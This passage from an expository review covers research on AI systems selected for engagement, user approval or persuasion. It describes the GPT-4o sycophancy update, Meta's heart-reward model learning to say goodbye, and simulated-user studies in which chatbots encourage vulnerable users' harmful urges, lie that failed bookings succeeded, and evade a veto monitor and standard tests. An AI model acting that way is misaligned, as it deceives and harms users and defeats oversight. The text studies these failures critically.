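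The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Overall, users said they wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets (0.06 standard deviations), but they valued its choices of political tweets less (−0.18). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

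Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The ten tweets came from a pool of only about twenty per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a larger pool might have given a better result. Ranking posts by what users say they want still selects them by their effect on the reader, measured by approval instead of clicks. The audit didn't check whether any of the tweets were true.

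### Reranking real feeds

An audit can't show how living with a different ranking affects people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, in which a browser extension rearranged the feed as it loaded. Moving hostile political posts down made users about 2 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made users about 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent.

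*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique in a larger experiment, which ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. It randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and another inserted news from 95 credible sources. On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

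Daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X suggests that ranking by predicted engagement doesn't necessarily maximize engagement, so an operator may be able to improve a ranking without reducing the time users spend. These effects are all small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

The study also came closer than the others to measuring accuracy, because it tested what people knew about the news. None of the five alternatives had a significant effect on their scores, including the one that added credible news to the feed.

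### When changing the user pays

The scores described so far predict a reaction to one reply or post. An operator can also reward a system for total engagement over many visits. The system can then increase its reward by changing users so that they engage more later.

Suppose a user of a companion app mentions on Monday that a friend hasn't called. One candidate reply suggests the friend may be busy and the user could call first. The other states, with no evidence, that the friend has lost interest. The second reply upsets the user, who ends the chat early, but by Tuesday the user has stopped turning to the friend and talks to the app instead.

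| Reply sent on Monday | Minutes on Monday | Minutes on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend may be busy | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The friend has lost interest | 4 | 10 | 14 |

A system that counts only Monday's minutes sends the first reply, and one that counts both days equally sends the fabrication. If Tuesday's minutes have weight γ, the fabrication wins when 4 + 10γ > 6 + 6γ, or γ > 0.5. By Tuesday the user does want the longer conversation, so a satisfaction survey that evening might not reveal a problem.

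Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe how a system that has to predict clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They showed that an obvious precaution, training the system only on immediate results so that it is never rewarded for later changes in the user, can fail. In one test, an action lowered a learning program's immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. Programs trained only on the immediate reward almost never learned to take this action. But when the researchers trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, large groups of programs often learned it, even though each program's own training still counted only the immediate reward.

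Commercial testing has a similar structure. Chai's scorers predicted at most the next few messages, but the company also compared the scorers by how many users remained after thirty days. Meta trained its model one reply at a time and then compared versions over a week. Choosing versions this way could favor one that makes users more dependent, even if nobody trained it to do so. The selection pressure is probably much weaker than in the experiment because a company compares only a few versions. Neither company reports testing for this effect.

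In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested recommenders on simulated users whose tastes shift with what they see. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. Penalizing shifts in taste during training raised the long-term recommender's score on initial tastes to 6.21 and lowered its engagement score to 5.28.

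Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would increase engagement. It therefore shows that this incentive can lead a recommender to shift tastes, but not how often that happens. Users' original tastes are also an imperfect standard, because people can be glad to have acquired a new interest. The short-term recommender shifted tastes too, though less, so a recommender can influence users even when it ignores future engagement.

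In an experiment with X users, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that they kept following them after switching the algorithm off. Nature Asia reports that people who switched from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one changed little in their views or the accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed therefore changed what users later chose to see, but the experiment doesn't show that X's system had learned to cause such changes because they increased engagement.

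### Choosing posts and writing replies

A feed can only rank posts that somebody has written. If no one has posted the false story that would hold a particular reader's attention longest, the feed can't show it. Writers learn what ranks well, and Stray and colleagues expect that a widely used ranking would change what journalists and politicians post, but such changes take time and depend on other people's decisions.

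A chatbot writes its own candidate replies. Best-of-n can only select from what the model drafts, and Chai's choice among four is a mild form of selection. A feed that picks ten posts from thousands may select much more strongly for engagement. Training the model for engagement removes the chatbot's limit, so it can produce a new sentence fitted to one user's worries, such as the claim that a particular friend has lost interest.

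A private chat also offers fewer chances for correction than a feed. Other readers can object to a false post, and the feed's pool may contain a better-informed post on the same subject. A chatbot's drafts all come from one model, and only the user sees the reply that is sent. But a chatbot's operator can train the model to be accurate, while a feed's operator has to work with whatever users post.

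### Whether engagement measures value

Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement is the right thing to measure in a social chatbot because its purpose is to entertain. This is reasonable for much of what such apps do. People finish novels they enjoy, and a chatbot playing a pirate misleads nobody when it lies about buried treasure. A lonely person may return to a companion chatbot every evening because the conversations help.

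Some of the evidence supports this view. Chai's users came back more often when the scorer avoided replies they would have rejected, even though their conversations hardly got longer. Crowdworkers in Pang and colleagues' study preferred replies that were likely to draw a long answer. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall.

Engagement seems to be a fair guide to enjoyment when people are choosing entertainment, but a poor one when a post or reply can hold their attention by provoking them. Selecting BlenderBot's replies to get any kind of answer made it more controversial without making its replies more popular, and Twitter users valued the political tweets that the algorithm chose less than the ones it would have left out.

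Even a perfect measure of enjoyment wouldn't measure truth, and people don't use companion apps only for fiction. After an hour of romance with a character, a user may ask it whether to stop taking a medicine. The user now needs a correct answer, but the scorer still ranks the candidates by how likely the user is to keep talking.

Companies could test the defense. Chai already followed randomly assigned groups of 10,000 people for a month. It could also have surveyed them on loneliness and well-being, and compared the accuracy of a sample of factual claims in the replies its scorer selected with that of claims in ordinary first drafts. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in their six-month study of feeds, but a feed mixes posts from hundreds of people, so their result is weak evidence about a single companion that someone talks to every night.

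## Learning from users' thumbs-up

Many chat apps put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, or a heart, next to each reply. A click is a clearer signal than a return visit because it is deliberate and applies to a particular reply. Unlike a paid rater comparing replies, the user usually sees only one and is judging an answer to their own question. Shapira and colleagues expect reward tilt to be strongest in this situation.

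### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users so heavily that they complained right away. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI says is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

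Giving more weight to thumbs-up clicks can change which reply scores higher overall, even when the scores on each signal stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and two points lower on the click signal. If clicks have 20% of the total weight, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. The lead changes when the weight on clicks passes one third.

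Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that this version stood out from a handful of candidates because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call."

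The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of training. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well when users vote on it, whether it has become more useful or more flattering. The testers' doubts were better evidence of which had happened, but OpenAI had not quantified them.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. But that version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding, although chief executive Sam Altman had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

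### What OpenAI established and what it changed

OpenAI described its explanation as an "early assessment." It did not publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the click signal, or say how much weight the signal had. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The click signal is therefore the most likely cause, but how much it contributed is unknown. OpenAI also gave no figures on whether the update made factual errors more common.

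OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to measure users' reactions differently. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the rollback, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But it still selects replies by their effect on users, and a system rewarded over a longer period can also gain by making users more dependent.

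In its second account, OpenAI promised more direct changes, including adding sycophancy tests to its release process and letting behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also changed the training for GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using that score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI did not say whether the grader used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the tests could miss any flattery that the grader fails to detect.

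OpenAI continued to use users' reactions. The program that decides which GPT-5 model should answer a message learns partly from how often users prefer each model's replies and from measured correctness. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback, without giving details, and that it still tracks whether people return. It later made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that the model was too formal. According to a notice quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests found no rise in sycophancy.

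OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### Meta's "Love" score

Meta has published the numbers missing from OpenAI's account. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart from the reply and the preceding conversation. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million training examples. They chose hearts partly because new users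 who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and varying only the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
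|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A 28% gain on such a rare event means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

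The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and one answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Chai's scorer, which instead predicted whether the user would keep talking, would have ranked such replies low.

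The reward model, which predicted hearts, was also bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, even though users did give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone. They did not report how accurate the three trained models were.

They also found that the score could forecast the results of release tests. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They suggest using it to screen new models, alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

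### Training on simulated users

Neither company published an experiment on what happens when a model can earn approval by harming the user. Running one on real people would be unethical, so *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated users with language models. The study used four settings, with about 130,000 different opening situations in total.

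| Setting | The simulated user | What the trained model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes an urge, such as drug use or theft, and wants support for it | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives higher ratings after trying it | Leave out the harms, so that more users go ahead |
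| Politics | Reveals a political leaning in a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot, usually the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, talked with a batch of users, and the simulator rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes replies marked good more likely and replies marked bad less likely. KTO doesn't require comparisons between two answers to the same message, so it suits the kind of feedback that apps collect. The researchers repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

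The original model had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost every setting, but it learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds. Similar behavior appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The loss of accuracy is clearest in the booking setting, where the chatbot could see the error message but told the user that the booking had gone through.

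### How a model learns to single out some users

At first, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. Most real people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Each conversation began with notes on the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

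The model can learn to exploit vulnerable users without planning to. Because it draws its words at random, some replies are slightly more encouraging than others. Such a reply gets a high rating when the user is vulnerable, so the conversation tends to become a thumbs-up example, while the same reply to another user gets a low rating and tends to become a thumbs-down example. Training adjusts the probability of a reply given all the text before it, including the notes, so encouragement becomes more likely after notes that suggest dependence and less likely after other notes. In the next round, replies to vulnerable users start out more encouraging, and the most encouraging of them again get the best ratings.

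How accurately a cue must identify vulnerable users to change which reply gets the higher expected rating depends on the ratings themselves. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If p is the probability that a user is vulnerable, encouragement has the higher expected rating when 9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p), which means p > 6/11, or about 55%. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model has no other information about them, caution has a much higher expected rating. But if a certain phrase appears in the notes of 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of others, a user with that phrase has a 65% chance of being vulnerable, so encouragement has the higher expected rating for that user.

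The word "gullible" may seem too obvious a cue, so the researchers also tried others, this time with half the users vulnerable. In one version, the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to distinguish them by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

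These versions show that the cue can be arbitrary, but not that a weak cue is enough when vulnerable users are rare. If half of all users are vulnerable, a weak cue can raise the probability that a given user is vulnerable above 55%, but if only 2% are, the cue has to be very reliable.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a reply, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. But a user's message and any stored memory contain information about the person who will click the thumbs-up.

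Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasons before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it concluded that a man three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job. These reasons may not reflect what produced the reply, but they suggest that someone checking them for ill intent could easily be reassured.

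### Safeguards that made the behavior subtler

One safeguard was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up to 75% of the data.

The other was a veto, in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before the chatbot learned from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best.

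In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model still let many of these replies through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error counted as deception.

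The veto removes replies that the second model classifies as harmful, but user ratings still decide which of the remaining replies the chatbot learns from. If users give a low rating to an admission of the error and the veto model blocks a lie, the best-rated reply left is one that avoids the subject in a way the veto model accepts. Each round of training then makes that reply more common. A user would eventually discover that the chatbot had lied about a booking when they turned up without a ticket, but they might never discover that it had hidden a software failure by talking them out of a trip.

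In the therapy and politics settings, by contrast, the veto model caught most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained looked far milder than the chatbot's usual output. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline examples, because the ratings still favored harmful behavior.

Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. The researchers used two sycophancy tests, which check whether a model's answers or feedback shift when the user states an opinion, and a test for toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user had been exploitable. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users, the scores were no different from the original model's. Safety examples improved some scores without making the chatbot much safer.

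A quiz question contains no sign of a dependent user, so it doesn't prompt the chatbot to behave differently. But the harmful behavior did spread beyond its original setting, as the chatbot trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings. Judging replies to the kinds of users seen in training caught obvious harm better than the standard tests, but only the developer has the training conversations.

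### Whether simulated users exaggerate the problem

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their experiment are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting a harmful choice leads to a good experience. The users are language models told to react in a certain way, and they rate every conversation. The experiment therefore can't show how often a real chatbot would learn such behavior.

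They argue in defense that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority. This is a good reply to the complaint that most people aren't so easily exploited, but real feedback is also much sparser than theirs. If users click on one reply in a thousand and 2% of them are vulnerable, a million replies produce about 20 clicks from vulnerable users, which might be too few for training to pick up a pattern. A billion replies would produce about 20,000, so the largest services have the most data from which a model could learn to single out vulnerable users.

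The deployed cases partly answer the objection. Real users reward some replies that are bad for them, as the thumbs-up ratings of risky Claude conversations also suggest. In Meta's test, a reward based on users' reactions changed a large production model within one training run, and giving that reward more weight changed the model more. At OpenAI, such a reward probably helped produce a model that encouraged harmful impulses. Both companies also used other rewards meant to prevent this. But Meta's version with the lower weight received more hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness and no obvious reward hacking, so learning from clicks doesn't have to go as badly as it did in the simulations.

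Neither case shows a model treating vulnerable people differently. GPT-4o flattered people so widely that users were mocking it within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Their reporting doesn't establish whether the chatbot had learned to treat these people differently or whether the same flattery affected them more. Neither company has published a comparison of replies to the same message from users with different histories.

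Ordinary release tests would probably not reveal the difference. If a chatbot encouraged only the 2% of users who rate encouragement highly, an A/B test would show a small improvement in ratings, and the other 98% would see nothing to complain about.

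## A reranker trained to change political opinions

Companies have mostly selected chatbot replies for approval or engagement, and have published little about how this affects accuracy. Replies can also be selected using a score that predicts belief shift, the change in a listener's opinion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used such a score to choose replies in thousands of political conversations, then fact-checked the replies. The researchers work at several universities and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

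The researchers ran three survey experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited UK adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and asked them to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Each participant then chatted with a language model instructed to argue for the statement, and rated their agreement again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The experiments covered 707 statements, balanced between left and right, and 19 language models. The 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once.

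The persuasive effect is the average final rating of the people a model tried to persuade, minus that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. If the two groups finish at 63 and 55, the effect is 8 points. Many political statements have no correct answer, so a change of opinion usually can't make someone more or less accurate. The researchers instead measured the accuracy of the models' factual claims.

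### How the reranker chose each reply

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. Participants gave their opinions only at the start and the end, so the records didn't show which reply changed someone's mind. The researchers therefore trained the model to predict persuasion at the end of a conversation from the messages up to a given point. Persuasion counted whether or not the claims that produced it were true.

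Suppose a participant objects that a new tram line would cost too much. One draft reply includes a figure for what traffic jams cost the city, another describes a commuter's day, and a third is a question about how the participant would rather spend the money. The reward model predicts how persuasive the conversation will be if it continues with each draft, and the participant sees only the highest-scoring one. The system wrote 12 drafts per turn in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

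Choosing again at every turn increases the selection pressure. With 12 candidates, the KL divergence for one reply is at most 1.57. Over seven replies, these limits add up to about 11, which is also the limit for picking the best of roughly 160,000 complete conversations. The actual divergence may be much lower, especially if the candidates resemble one another.

### What the reranker changed

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The 81% of claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their average accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automatic ones. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is less informative about other models.

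In the second experiment, the researchers tested reranking on two open models, the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They also tested fine-tuning these models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Different participants talked to versions with reranking, fine-tuning, both or neither, so the researchers could separate the two effects. They tested only reranking on the commercial models, which were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

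| Method | Persuasive effect | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking, Llama models | +2.32 points | +1.15 | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 points* | +0.42 | +4.89 points |
| Reranking, commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 points* | +0.11* | −1.20 points* |
| Reranking, commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 points | +0.32* | −0.30 points* |

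An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

Reranking made the Llama models about a third more persuasive, and they lost about one point of accuracy for each point of persuasion they gained. The smaller model gained the most. Its persuasive effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above the 8.6 points of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

The loss of accuracy is small but statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1 points. The number of inaccurate claims rises faster than their share, because reranked conversations also contain more claims. Suppose conversations normally average five claims, 25% of them inaccurate. With reranking, they would average 6.15 claims, 27.2% of them inaccurate. Inaccurate claims would rise by a third, from 1.25 to 1.67 per conversation, and accurate claims would rise from 3.75 to 4.48.

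The accuracy figures leave out conversations with no factual claims, about a quarter of the conversations with the Llama models. Reranking may have added a claim or two to conversations that would otherwise have had none and so been left out. The conversations compared with and without reranking may therefore differ in more than the choice of replies, which makes the 2.22-point estimate less certain.

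Fine-tuning also selects by effect, since the researchers chose the training conversations for their persuasiveness, yet it made the models more accurate. This is probably because many of the conversations came from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama model and 69% for the smaller one, so the Llama models may have learned to imitate GPT-4o in some ways. Fine-tuning may have failed to increase persuasion because some conversations produced large changes of opinion only when the participant was easy to persuade. Reranking avoids part of this problem by comparing replies to the same person.

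### Why commercial models gained less

Averaged over the two experiments, reranking added 0.63 points to the commercial models' persuasive effect, about a quarter of the gain for the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because developers had already trained the commercial models heavily, which made their drafts more alike. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. Halving the spread of the scores would therefore halve the expected gain in score, and going from 12 candidates to 20 would recover little of that loss.

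The reranker would probably have changed opinions more if it had had a wider choice of replies. All the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, which the researchers had assigned at random. If that strategy was storytelling, for example, the reward model could pick the best story but not a list of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of the reranker's effect as a lower bound.

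Reranking had no clear effect on the commercial models' accuracy, but the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may still apply to them. If they lost accuracy at the same rate as the Llama models, a gain of 0.80 points in persuasion would come with a loss of about 0.77 points in accuracy. The confidence interval in the third experiment, from a loss of 1.08 points to a gain of 0.47, includes a loss of that size.

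In about half of the reranked conversations, the reward model also received personal information, including the participant's initial opinion, age, gender and political views. This added 0.9 points to the persuasive effect of the Llama models with reranking alone. It added 0.35 points for the commercial models in the third experiment, but that result was statistically unclear. Tailoring replies to the individual therefore made little difference on average, though it could have a larger effect on a small group, like the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

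### Larger losses of accuracy had other causes

The study's biggest drops in accuracy did not come from the reranker. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made the model 3.5 points more persuasive and lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, so the experiment can't show whether the update involved selection for users' reactions.

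| Commercial model, without reranking | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 points | 88.8% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 points | 76.2% |

The three OpenAI models fit a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but Grok-3 was the least accurate of the four and only slightly more persuasive than the least persuasive model. Among the open models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them added about 1.8 points of persuasion and 5 points of accuracy. A model can therefore improve at both, and whether accuracy falls depends on how a developer makes the model more persuasive.

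Prompts also caused large losses. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for stories, appeals to the participant's moral values, or "deep canvassing," which means drawing out someone's views before arguing. The most effective prompt asked for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Its persuasive effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3 points.

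Asking the most persuasive models for high-quality facts made them less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues explain many of their results by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes in a conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the prompt that asked for facts, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, density and persuasion correlated at 0.77, though with a very wide margin of error (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The pattern also held when the researchers used participants'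 ratings of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims.

Making more claims doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In the third experiment, models that had to argue from what other people believe made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 under the basic prompt, but were slightly less persuasive. The kind of information seems to matter as well as the amount.

Density also explains only a small part of the reranker's effect. Reranking added 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations. At 0.3 points per claim, this would raise persuasion by about 0.35 points, far less than the actual 2.32. This is a rough estimate, because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing prompts that also differ in other ways. Still, most of the gain probably came from other qualities of the chosen replies, such as better arguments or a closer fit to the participant's last message.

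### Whether the false claims persuaded people

Persuasive methods might make models less accurate because false claims persuade people better than true ones. Inaccuracy could also be a by-product of something else that makes a model persuasive, such as making more claims. In the first case, a developer who removed the false claims to make the model accurate would also lose much of its persuasive effect.

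The researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary prompt for facts. The share of accurate claims was 2.5 points lower with the instruction to fabricate. The persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that falsehood doesn't persuade, because the instruction hardly changed the amount of falsehood. If a conversation has ten claims, raising the false share by 2.5 percentage points adds one false claim every four conversations. The confidence interval includes gains in persuasion of up to 0.28 points. If both versions made ten claims, a false claim could therefore add 1.1 points more than the true one it replaced, while an average claim adds only about 0.3. The experiment can't rule out that false claims are several times as persuasive as true ones.

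A second analysis gives better evidence. For every combination of model, prompt and training method, the researchers related the average change in opinion to the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. Among combinations with the same total, those with more inaccurate claims didn't change opinions more in any experiment, as they should have if inaccurate claims were more persuasive. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim went with a further 0.31 points of opinion change, and each additional inaccurate claim with 0.01. In the second, the figures were 0.49 and 0.14, though that gap could be due to chance.

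These are correlations, and weaker models can distort them. The first experiment included models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, which made many false claims and also argued badly, so false claims were associated with much less persuasion in that experiment. Nobody randomly assigned true and false versions of the same claim, which would be the direct test. The evidence favors the view that false claims are a by-product, but most of it comes from this correlational analysis rather than from instructing models to fabricate.

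AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute's own account of the study, suggests that a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of accurate facts. This could explain both the results of the prompt for facts, which pushed models to make many more claims, and the reranker's smaller loss of accuracy. In the example of a conversation that goes from 5 claims to 6.15, the share of false claims would rise from 25% to 27.2% if 37% of the added claims were false.

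If inaccuracy is a by-product, excluding false claims might make replies only slightly less persuasive. But listeners could still end up misinformed, since a model could argue for the tram line using only true facts and never mention its cost. A later section covers instructions to use only accurate claims.

### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training method and use of personal information. They did this with existing conversations instead of building a new system. They trained a statistical model to predict the average change in opinion for each combination, used it to pick the 500 conversations with the largest predicted change, and measured the actual change in those conversations. They made each prediction without using data from the conversation in question, so they weren't simply picking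 the ones that had turned out well.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These 500 conversations contained roughly seven false claims each, compared with about one in an average conversation, and about three times as many true claims as average. The reranker probably contributed only a small part of the total persuasive effect. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the study, it raised the average effect from 11.8 to 12.7 points. The choice of model and the prompt asking for facts made a larger difference, so the 30% figure doesn't measure reranking's effect on accuracy.

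### Limits of the experiments

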